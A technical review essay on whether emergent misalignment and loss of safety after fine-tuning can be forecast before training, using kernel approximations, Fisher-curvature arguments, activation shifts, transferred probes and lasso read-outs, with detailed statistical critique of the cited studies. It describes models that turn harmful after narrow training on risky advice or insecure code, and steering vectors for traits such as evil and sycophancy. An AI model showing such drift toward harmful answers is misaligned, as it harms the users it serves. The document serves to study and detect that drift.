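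Kernel regression consistently performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of those 12 consistently showed kernel behaviour. With 16 examples per label, it reached 88.3 per cent accuracy on a film-review task, compared with 89.0 for fine-tuning. On a task of sorting questions by type, it reached only 56.0 per cent, compared with 80.3.

To meet the first condition, a linearised model only had to recover at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning produced, so a model could pass and still make large forecasting errors. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers.

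The wording of the task made a large difference. The sentiment prompts ask the model to complete "It was" with a word such as "great" or "terrible", which is close to what it learned in pretraining. The prompt for sorting questions adds only a colon. When the researchers replaced prompts with a new classification layer, the gap between kernel regression and fine-tuning grew to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been about 3. This pattern fits their theorem that very wide networks show kernel behaviour if the pretrained network can already solve the prompted task, because training then has little to change.

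Training a safe chat model on thousands of harmful answers is a less favourable case. The starting model rarely produces such answers, so the errors are likely to be larger and the weights may have to move further. The experiments covered only classification from small datasets, so they are weak evidence about this kind of fine-tuning.

The choice of optimiser also matters. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's update. Early in training with a small learning rate, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry. In the one-layer example, this replaces *m* with sign(*m*). If *m* is (0.9, 0.1), ordinary gradient descent changes the outputs for the test inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a ratio of nine to one, while the sign method changes them equally. Malladi and colleagues derive a kernel for this early stage, but they cite a proof that no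 kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

LoRA causes less difficulty in theory. Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning by gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel. This is because LoRA's random initial matrix acts as a random projection of the gradients and approximately preserves their inner products.

Later papers disagree about how reliable the approximation is. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites empirical support for it in pretrained language models and builds a training method on it. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out that Malladi and colleagues' results include cases where the approximation fails. They add a penalty for moving away from the starting weights and prove an upper bound, which grows with training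 time, on the gap between the trained model and its linear approximation.

Their measurements on RoBERTa-base with LoRA only partly support the penalty. On one sentiment task, the gap was 2.79 with no penalty, 1.71 with the strongest penalty and 3.40 with the weakest. The strongest penalty also reduced accuracy from 91.6 to 89.3 per cent.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to forecast accuracy before training. They computed it on 32 training examples and took its condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. When they trained the same set of weights on four datasets, the condition numbers were about 2,320, 451, 39 and 10, and the accuracies after training were 73.3, 83.6, 88.2 and 89.5 per cent. Accuracy rose as the condition number fell, but there were only four datasets. Within a dataset, the condition number did not reliably track accuracy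 when they changed which weights to train. They also predicted success at the intended task, which may be easier than predicting a side effect.

The evidence closest to current chat models comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on a financial sentiment task and compared the kernel during training with the initial one. Its size changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. A change in size alone affects only the speed of training, so the initial kernel could still rank the effects correctly.

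Even a cosine of 0.99 may be too low to predict side effects accurately. At that value, the paper's theorem allows an error at each step of up to 14 per cent of a scale set by the sizes of the kernel and the training errors. The strongest interactions, which are probably between similar texts, dominate that scale. An error that is small on that scale could therefore still be larger than the weak effect of financial training on an unrelated question.

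### What breaks the argument

The one-step formula uses the errors at the start, but over many epochs training shrinks some errors faster than others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the error term as evolving gradually during fine-tuning. This can reverse a forecast even if the activations never change. Suppose two training examples have activations (2, 0) and (0, 1), and both have an error of +1. The one-step formula gives *m* = (1, 0.5), so it predicts that the output for the test input (1, 0) will rise twice as much as the output for (0, 1). But training to zero error adds (0.5, 1) to *w*, so the output for (0, 1) ends up rising twice as much as the output for (1, 0). Kernel regression gets this order right because it solves for the end of training.

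If training changes the layers below the output, the trained model no longer uses the activation recorded from the starting model. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) derives that features change in proportion to the errors on the training examples. Datasets that teach the model outputs to which it assigns low probability should therefore tend to change its features most, and these are also the datasets a developer most needs to screen. A forecast may still hold if the features change somewhat. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found support in language models for a weaker condition than unchanged features, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during training.

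The formulas predict changes in logits, but a behaviour score comes from a judge reading sampled answers and does not change linearly with the logits. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of a harmful first token by 2 relative to all the alternatives. If the token's probability was 0.1 per cent, it rises to about 0.7 per cent, which may be too small a change to detect in 50 samples. If it was 30 per cent, it rises to 76 per cent. Even with an accurate forecast of the logit changes, predicting the score would require the starting probabilities and some account of how the rest of the answer develops.

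### When the starting gradient misses the damage

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask when overlap between fine-tuning directions and alignment-sensitive directions foretells damage. They measure alignment by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers, and assume that the starting model is already optimal. At an optimum the first-order change is zero, so a small weight change Δθ causes a loss of alignment of about

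½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how much the model's answer probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. The loss is quadratic in Δθ, so doubling Δθ quadruples the damage and reversing it makes no difference. A linear forecast of outputs would also get this behaviour measure wrong.

Fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safety, even though most weight changes should be harmless if F is large in only a few directions. A random change to a billion weights puts only about a millionth of its squared length into any given set of 1,000 directions. Springer and colleagues distinguish two ways fine-tuning can still cause damage. If the starting gradient already overlaps with the sensitive directions, where F is large, the weights move into them in proportion to training time *t*, and damage grows as *t*². A forecast from the starting gradient can detect this.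 If they barely overlap at first, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still bend the path towards the sensitive directions.

A two-weight example shows the bending. Let *a* be a weight that the new task uses and *b* a weight to which alignment is sensitive, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

−a + kab.

The starting gradient is (−1, 0), which has no component along *b*, so an overlap score computed before training would be exactly zero. But gradient descent in small steps increases *a* to about *t*, which creates a slope of *kt* along *b*, and *b* drifts to about −*kt*²/2. If the damage is ½λb², it grows as λk²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

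Springer and colleagues call the general version the Alignment Instability Condition. It holds when sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, the starting gradient is nearly orthogonal to them, and the curvature pushes the weights into them with at least a certain strength. They conclude that damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time and is "structurally inevitable". They therefore argue that defences which only remove the overlapping part of the starting gradient give false reassurance.

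The proof doesn't fully support the fourth-power law. Its lower bound subtracts a remainder of order *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ early in training, so the bound can be negative when the law is supposed to apply. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its damage is exactly quadratic. The experiments confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they don't measure the curvature term or how damage grows over time. The safer conclusion is that low overlap at the start does not rule out damage later.

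In their main experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had a judge rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. They projected each model's weight change to 4,096 dimensions and put the result into the quadratic formula to get an Overlap Score. With full fine-tuning, the score separated harmless datasets from dangerous ones, except for 100 instruction-following examples that earlier researchers had selected for their tendency to damage safety. With LoRA, the relationship between overlap and harmfulness was unclear, which is a serious limitation because many studies of emergent misalignment use LoRA.

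The harmfulness ratings also depend on the starting model and training settings. Full fine-tuning on 100 school maths problems raised Qwen's rating from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.78 it reached after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The same problems raised Llama's rating only from 1.11 to 1.38. Qwen's learning rate was twice as high, so the difference may not come from the model alone.

The score requires the weight change, and therefore a finished training run, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk in advance. Replacing the weight change with the starting gradient would make the score a true forecast, but it would then miss the damage their theory predicts. The curvature term could account for that damage in advance, since it depends only on the starting weights and the dataset. Springer and colleagues suggest estimating this term before training, but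 they also say that doing so takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also finds that first-order explanations are incomplete. Training examples whose gradients conflict with safety can cause it to collapse, but safety also collapses without them. The paper finds that the model's internal representation of a harmful request survives, and that the main change is in the late layers, which turn that representation into a refusal or an answer. If this is right, activations from earlier layers could look much the same before and after harmful training, and a forecast would need information about how the late layers use them.

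## Comparing activations before and after training

Activations from the starting model can predict the trained model's behaviour only if training preserves some connection between the two. The connection is closest when training moves every prompt's activation by the same vector δ. A linear read-out with weights *w* then gives

w · (h(x) + δ) = w · h(x) + w · δ,

so every prompt's score changes by the same amount and the ranking stays as it was. If each prompt moves in a direction of its own, its starting activation may contain little information about where it ends up. Measurements on real models fall between these extremes.

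### How prompts move during training

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded activations for the same prompts before and after LoRA fine-tuning and subtracted one from the other:

Δ(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x).

They computed this shift for training prompts and evaluation prompts, leaving out the answers, at layers 32 and 64 of two 64-layer Qwen models. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and used the 1,414 general user questions for evaluation. In the other two, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, once on the same advice and once on insecure code, and used the 320 harmfulness questions. The training loss covered only the answers and set no target for the prompt activations, which moved because the weights that produce the answers also process the prompts.

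To compare the shifts, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They computed the mean μ of the training-prompt shifts and the first *k* principal components, v_1 to v_k. They then approximated each evaluation prompt's shift *x* from these alone,

x̂ = μ + Σ_j ((x − μ) · v_j) v_j,

and took the cosine between x̂ and *x*. Suppose μ is (1, 0, 0), the only component is (0, 1, 0), and an evaluation prompt shifts by (1, 2, 1). The mean alone has a cosine of 0.41 with that shift. Adding the component gives (1, 2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.91.

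At the last prompt token, the cosine rose steadily with the number of components and reached about 0.7 to 0.9 at 128. Projecting a shift onto 128 random directions in the model's 5,120 dimensions would give a cosine of only about √(128/5,120), or 0.16. The activations for evaluation prompts therefore shift largely along the same directions as those for training prompts. This may not be specific to the training data, though, because a model's activations usually vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions. Components from a different fine-tuning run might also reconstruct the shifts fairly well.

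Zhang and colleagues also tested the mean shift μ by itself, adding a multiple of it to each evaluation prompt's starting activation and comparing the result with the real activation after training. At layer 32, in the middle of the network, this increased the cosine similarity between the two, but at layer 64, the last layer, it sometimes did not.

### Overlap before training

All of these measurements require the trained model. The next one tests whether the starting model alone is enough to predict which evaluation prompts' activations will move most like those of the training prompts. The one-step derivation suggests that it is, because training on one text affects another more when their activations are similar.

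Zhang and colleagues took the training prompts' activations in the starting model and computed their mean *m* and principal components u_1 to u_k. For an evaluation prompt with activation *a*, the overlap is

‖Σ_j ((a − m) · u_j) u_j‖ / ‖a − m‖.

The overlap is 1 if the prompt differs from the average training prompt only along these *k* directions, and 0 if it differs only along others. The formula compares lengths, so an overlap of 0.8 means the *k* directions account for 64 per cent of the squared length of the difference.

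They plotted each prompt's overlap against its reconstruction cosine and fitted a curve that rises and then levels off. The average R² of these fits, in per cent, was:

| Layer | Components | Last token | Last token, random directions | Mean | Mean, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 72.7 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 5.6 |
| 32 | 128 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 24.6 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 16 | 29.5 | 2.7 | 14.4 | 2.1 |
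| 64 | 128 | 26.3 | 4.4 | 17.7 | 1.0 |

With 128 components at layer 32, overlap at the last token accounts for most of the variation in how well the training shifts reconstruct an evaluation prompt's shift. The relationship is much weaker for the mean over tokens and at layer 64, the last layer. LoRA training also changes earlier layers, so the strong relationship that the output-layer derivation suggests at layer 64 need not hold.

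For the random control, the researchers replaced the principal components with the same number of random directions. Almost every prompt has about 16 per cent of its length in a random 128-dimensional subspace, which leaves little variation for a curve to fit. The low R² values rule out the possibilities that any 128 directions would work and that the way overlap is calculated creates the relationship on its own.

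The random-direction control does not show that the prompts have to come from the training data. The principal components of any large set of user questions would capture the main ways prompts differ, which random directions do not. If components from unrelated prompts worked equally well, overlap would measure how typical a question is rather than how closely it resembles the fine-tuning data. A fairer control would use the principal components of another dataset's prompts.

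Random directions can still contain useful information, despite the result of the control. The same researchers' lasso read-outs predict harmlessness scores from 150 random projections, because lasso gives each projection its own weight, whereas overlap combines them into one number.

High overlap predicts only that training will shift a prompt's activations in a similar way to those of the training prompts. Predicting harm would also have to take into account the prompt's activations before training, just as predicting it from changes in logits would have to take into account the initial logits.

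### Probes carried over to a later model

A more direct test is to fit a probe to one model and apply it, unchanged, to a model trained from it. If the probe detects a property of the text itself, training cannot change the correct answer, so any loss of accuracy must come from changes in the activations.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on pretrained models and applied them to fine-tuned successors. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in which both classes contain alarming words, such as the safe "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe "How can I kill a person?" For each of four pretrained models, Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt and fitted a logistic regression. Tsatsos then applied the probe,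 with its original standardisation, to two of the model's successors, the developer's instruct model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

Tsatsos also measured how far training rotated the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts.

| Pretrained model | AUROC before | Change, distilled | Change, instruct | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, instruct |
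|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

The probes performed almost as well after training, even though the direction they depend on rotated by up to 35 degrees. The models had changed enough to make this a meaningful test. In a preliminary run, the distilled models' activations had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of the pretrained models. Tsatsos excluded checkpoints that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning alone, because their activations had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 and a probe could hardly fail on them.

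A probe can still work after a rotation because its score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along its weights. If the two classes were round clouds of equal size, a rotation by θ would leave the probe with cos θ of the available separation, or 82 to 86 per cent in the distilled models. The probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, though Tsatsos treats this comparison as exploratory. Directions built from 38 labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by broadly similar amounts. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

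The probes' rankings remained more reliable after training than their thresholds did. Tsatsos tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection that includes harmless prompts written to sound harmful. At the default threshold, they wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these prompts in the pretrained models and 38 to 68 per cent in the distilled ones, while the AUROC changed by no more than 0.042. These results are consistent with training adding a similar amount to most scores.

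Part of the probes' success may come from wording, because a probe that relies partly on vocabulary should transfer easily when both models receive the same words. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes, and 0.640 on OR-Bench, where the pretrained models' probes had between 0.669 and 0.840. Tsatsos did not measure behaviour, so the results show that information about a request survives training, but not whether the model uses it.

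### Text positions and the answer position

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared what probes can detect with what models answer when judging whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The study used six pretrained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which had received instruction tuning and, in most cases, further training on preferences or rewards. Laubrock reports the separation between human and AI texts as d′, roughly the distance between their average scores in standard deviations. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. A negative d′ means the ranking is worse than chance.

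To test whether probes transfer, Laubrock fitted a probe at every layer of one version of the model and tested it on the other, in both directions. When the activations came from the tokens of the text, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. Many of these probes had the highest d′ the data allowed, which could hide a loss. The short chat messages left room to detect one, and the largest loss in any model was 0.16. At the last prompt position, where the model forms its answer, the average losses in the upper third of the network ranged from 0.7 to 1.9.

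This fits with Tsatsos's result. Tsatsos's prompts had no chat template, so their last eight tokens were part of the request itself. The last token of a chat prompt is closer to Laubrock's answer position, and it is also where Zhang and colleagues found the strong link between overlap and shift. A forecasting read-out uses only the starting model's activations. Those activations need to be informative about the outcome, which is a weaker requirement than having a probe transfer to the trained model.

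Laubrock then copied activations from one version into the other while the model judged a text, a technique called activation patching. On textbook summaries, Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, had a d′ of 0.43 after pretraining and −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. Copying the pretrained model's text activations into the fine-tuned model at layer 16 left d′ near chance, at −0.11, while copying the activations for the question and answer cue that follow the text raised it to 0.41. Text activations did transfer part of the change in Apertus up to layer 12, but in OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, they transferred none at any layer.

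Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", show why activations might be more useful for forecasting than the starting model's answers. Probes of the pretrained models' activations separated true from false statements perfectly in both OLMo 2 and Apertus, but the models' answers had a d′ of only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to the maximum of 4.54 for Apertus. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning also changed how the model represented the statement itself. Copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 from the fine-tuned model transferred 82 per cent of the improvement.

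But training did not always bring the answers closer to what the probes could detect. Post-training improved several models' judgements of negated statements but reduced the average d′ of authorship judgements by 0.34, even though probes could detect authorship well beforehand. The training data probably explain part of this difference. Laubrock found thousands of true-or-false questions in the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus, and no requests to judge authorship.

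Laubrock tested the effect of the data by fine-tuning the pretrained OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news articles. The trained models reached a d′ of 2.18 on separate newspaper texts and 1.39 on textbook summaries. On the short chats their d′ was −0.58, which means they tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages.

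Laubrock also fitted a probe to the pretrained model's activations on held-out news and applied it to the chats. The trained models' answers on the chats tracked this probe's outputs. This comes close to a forecast made before training. It needs no scores from a finished run, because the probe learns from the same kind of labelled examples as the model. It may not need activations either, since classifiers based on word frequencies separated the human and AI texts about as well as the probes did and might have predicted the same failure.

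### Trait directions from early in pretraining

A direction can also last through much longer training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026) followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model to write with and without the trait, and took the difference between the mean activations over the two sets of text as the trait's direction. To test the direction, they added it to a model's activations while the model answered neutral prompts, and had a judge rate how strongly the trait appeared.

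Directions extracted after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining still increased the traits in the fully post-trained model, although later ones generally worked better. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining, but this is far higher than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions.

This is weaker evidence for forecasting than it may seem. Adding a vector that has a cosine of 0.3 with the later direction moves activations along that direction by 0.3 times the vector's length, which can change behaviour if the vector is long enough. A read-out using the same vector would mostly measure other directions, and variation along those could obscure the signal. The directions also did not always persist. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the work on Apertus, evil directions from before 13 trillion training tokens had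 almost no effect on the instruct model.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The studies of distillation and post-training used broad data, while most experiments on emergent misalignment use thousands of examples of one kind. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that such narrow training changes activations in an unusually uniform way. They studied 33 models that researchers had trained to have a known peculiarity, including six with emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens.

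The averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens most closely associated with the difference included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

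They then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. With the activation results and five chances to question the models, it identified the broad purpose for 91 per cent of them. Without the activation results, it identified 39 per cent, even with 50 chances. The traces were still legible when the fine-tuned models were compared with the pretrained model, although that difference also included all of the chat training. Broad chat training on its own left few or no detectable traces.

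Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example has the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by always encoding that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as overfitting would imply. The third, a Gemma model, was sensitive to any such replacement, which makes its result hard to interpret.

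Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. For models that learned false facts from 40,000 documents, adding 4,000 ordinary web texts substantially reduced the traces. When 40,000 web texts were added, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models, most noticeably a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain part of the reduction.

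These findings suggest that the overlap result may generalise less well beyond narrow datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained on narrow datasets, where a large common shift would make the activations of training and evaluation prompts move alike whatever their content. A common shift also preserves the ranking of prompts under a fixed linear read-out, which should make prompt-level forecasts easier. With the mixed data that developers commonly use, the shift is likely to be smaller and less uniform, so forecasts from the starting activations may be less accurate. Repeating the overlap experiment with ordinary conversations mixed into the financial advice would show how much of the 83.9 per cent depends on the narrowness of the data.

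## Regression experiments: predicting alignment scores prompt by prompt

High overlap with the training prompts predicts how a question's activation will move, but not how the model will answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore also fitted read-outs that used each evaluation question's activations, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how harmless the model's answers would be afterwards.

The researchers ran every regression twice, once with activations from the instruct model they were about to fine-tune and once with activations from the pretrained model it was built from. They did this partly to investigate what causes emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If training on bad advice mainly erodes a model's safety training, the model may fall back on patterns from pretraining, and the pretrained model's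 activations might then help predict which questions will get misaligned answers.

### The experiment step by step

The experiment used three combinations of model, training data and questions:

| Label | Model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | Evaluation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, general | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Risky financial advice | 1,414 general user questions |
| Finance, harmfulness | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Risky financial advice | 320 harmfulness questions |
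| Code, harmfulness | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Insecure code | 320 harmfulness questions |

The harmfulness questions come from *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), in which Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested whether misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful. Zhang and colleagues collected the general questions by asking three commercial language models what users commonly ask and removing duplicates. They kept a few ambiguous requests for variety, such as "Review this draft" with no draft attached.

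For each combination, the procedure was:

1. Run every question through the model before fine-tuning, without an answer, and record the activations after layer 64, the last layer.
2. Reduce them to one vector per question, either the last token's activation or the mean over the prompt.
3. Project that vector onto 150 random directions and square the results, which gives 150 features per question.
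4. Fine-tune the model with LoRA, sample 50 or 100 answers to each question, and average the judge's harmlessness ratings.
5. Fit a lasso read-out from the features to the scores on some of the questions, and test it on the others.
6. Repeat the analysis on 200 shuffled versions of the scores.

The features discard most of the activation, since 150 random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space capture on average only about 3 per cent of a vector's squared length. Other features computed from the same activations might therefore predict better. Another random draw might also do better or worse, but Zhang and colleagues don't report results for more than one.

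It is also unclear what the directions were. The main text once calls them "random activations", while the formula and table captions refer to directions. If they were the activations of randomly chosen texts, they would tend to point the way real activations do, and the features would contain more than 3 per cent of each prompt's activation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives the cross-validated R² of all twelve read-outs, with the standard deviation across folds after the ± sign.

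| Combination | Summary | Pretrained model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, general | Last token | 0.41 ± 0.04 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |
| Finance, general | Mean | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.44 ± 0.05 |
| Finance, harmfulness | Last token | 0.46 ± 0.11 | 0.49 ± 0.09 |
| Finance, harmfulness | Mean | 0.48 ± 0.11 | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Code, harmfulness | Last token | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.38 ± 0.08 |
| Code, harmfulness | Mean | 0.27 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.11 |

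The gains look smaller when the errors are expressed in points on the 100-point harmlessness scale. The baseline here is the RMSE from predicting the mean score for every question.

| Combination | Summary | Baseline RMSE | Pretrained RMSE | Instruct RMSE | Instruct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, general | Last token | 26.5 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 5.8 |
| Finance, general | Mean | 26.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 6.8 |
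| Finance, harmfulness | Last token | 24.1 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 7.0 |
| Finance, harmfulness | Mean | 24.1 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Code, harmfulness | Last token | 24.0 | 19.4 | 18.6 | 5.4 |
| Code, harmfulness | Mean | 24.0 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 3.2 |

The most accurate read-out reduces the typical error by about a third, and the least accurate by 13 per cent. With the most accurate one, a predicted score of 40 would typically mean a real score between 24 and 56. That is too imprecise to replace testing an individual question, but it could help decide which questions to test first. If predictions and scores were roughly normally distributed, an R² of 0.52 would mean that about 76 per cent of question pairs were ranked correctly, and an R² of 0.22 about 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

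The average score also affects what the forecasts mean. In related runs, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same financial advice and got average harmlessness scores of about 68 on a sample of the general questions and 22 on the harmfulness questions. The second regression used the Coder model, so its average may differ. If it was similarly low, the read-out was mostly separating bad results from worse ones and finding the few questions the model still answered safely.

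The pretrained model's activations predicted the scores almost as well as the instruct model's. The instruct model was ahead in four of the six comparisons, and the gap was never more than about 0.06. Instruction and safety training therefore added little information that the read-outs could use. This fits Tsatsos's finding that probes for harmful requests still work after post-training, and suggests that the read-outs depend mainly on properties of the question that both models represent.

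### Folds, penalty and error bars

Zhang and colleagues state neither the number of folds nor how they set lasso's penalty. The number of folds can be worked out from the published intervals. Each 95 per cent interval for R² extends about 1.044 fold standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which is exactly what five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times would give with the Nadeau–Bengio correction:

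2.01 × √(1/50 + 1/4) = 1.044.

The 50 is the number of fold scores, 1/4 is the ratio of test questions to training questions, and 2.01 is the usual multiplier for a 95 per cent interval with 50 scores. The correction adds the 1/4 because the 50 scores are not independent measurements. They all come from the same questions, divided in different ways.

The RMSE intervals seem to omit the correction, because their widths match 2.01 × √(1/50), or 0.28 standard deviations. For the most accurate read-out, the published interval is 15.9 to 17.0, but with the correction it would be about 14.2 to 18.6. The R² intervals are a better guide to the uncertainty. They run from 0.42 to 0.62 for the most accurate read-out and from 0.10 to 0.34 for the least accurate.

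The results for harmfulness questions vary so much more because their test folds are smaller. Splitting the 320 harmfulness questions into five folds leaves 64 for each test, while splitting the larger set of 1,414 leaves about 283. Lasso also has only 256 harmfulness questions from which to fit 150 weights, so its R² on them might rise with more questions.

Using the held-out questions to choose the penalty could bias the results. *LassoCV*, from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, tries 100 penalties by default and chooses one by cross-validation, which avoids this bias if it runs separately within each training set.

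The shuffled results give some reassurance. If Zhang and colleagues had chosen the penalty with the best held-out R² after every shuffle, some of the shuffled scores should have been above zero, but the reported ranges are entirely below zero. They could still have tuned the penalty once on the real scores and reused it for the shuffles. With only one setting to tune, the bias would probably be small compared with an R² of 0.4 or 0.5.

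### What the p-value adds

All twelve read-outs have the same permutation p-value, 1/201 or 0.00498, which is the lowest that 200 shuffles can give.

scikit-learn's *permutation_test_score* function runs this kind of test, and its documentation gives the null hypothesis as independence between features and targets. Rejecting it shows that the activations and the scores are related, however weakly. For the 1,414 general questions, the shuffled R² values mostly fell between −0.009 and −0.003. A read-out with an R² of 0.01 would probably have scored higher than all 200 shuffles and received the same p-value as the one with 0.44, even though its forecasts would be nearly worthless. According to the documentation, the test can give low p-values even when the data has only weak structure.

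### Last token or mean?

With financial advice, the mean over prompt tokens did slightly better than the last token. The instruct model's R² was higher by 0.055 on the general questions, about one standard deviation across folds, and by 0.036 on the harmfulness questions, less than half a standard deviation. With insecure code, the last token was better by 0.16. The pretrained model shows the same pattern with smaller differences, but its read-outs predict the same scores, so this is not independent confirmation.

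The variation between folds is only a rough standard for judging these differences. If both summaries do badly on the same difficult folds, the difference between them may be quite stable even though each R² varies a lot. A proper test therefore uses the differences within folds. scikit-learn's *Statistical comparison of models using grid search* explains how to do this with the Nadeau–Bengio correction. For five folds repeated ten times, the test statistic is

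t = d̄ / (s_d √(1/50 + 1/4)),

where d̄ is the average difference in R² and s_d is the standard deviation of the 50 differences.

The correction can change the conclusion. In scikit-learn's worked example, the fold scores of two classifiers have a correlation of 0.88. The p-value for the difference between the classifiers is 0.005 without the correction and 0.227 with it.

Zhang and colleagues report no paired test and don't give s_d. But s_d depends only on the two published standard deviations and the correlation ρ between the summaries' fold scores:

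s_d² = s_last² + s_mean² − 2ρ s_last s_mean.

One can therefore calculate the test's result for different values of ρ. A |t| above 2.01 would be significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Instruct model | Better summary | Difference in R² | \|t\| if ρ = 0 | \|t\| if ρ = 0.5 | \|t\| if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, general | Mean | 0.055 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Finance, harmfulness | Mean | 0.036 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
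| Code, harmfulness | Last token | 0.160 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

The last token's advantage for insecure code is probably real, at least for this trained model and these 320 questions. Allowing for three comparisons raises the threshold to about 2.5, which the result would still exceed if the fold scores had a correlation above about 0.2. The mean's small advantage on the harmfulness questions after financial training could easily be chance. On the general questions, whether the difference is real depends on a correlation that can't be calculated without the fold scores.

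It is unclear why the last token should matter more for insecure code. Zhang and colleagues note that training on insecure code makes answers to ordinary questions both more harmful and more like code. The model computes the start of its answer at the last prompt token, so the activation there may best predict which questions are likely to get code in reply. None of their experiments tests this explanation. The result also comes from only one insecure-code run, which is too little to support a general rule that the last token works better for code data and the mean works better for advice data.

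### The same activations with two datasets

The two regressions on harmfulness questions used the same Coder model and the same 320 questions, so their inputs, recorded before training, were identical and only the scores differed. With the mean summary from the instruct model, the read-out had an R² of 0.52 for the model trained on financial advice and 0.22 for the one trained on insecure code.

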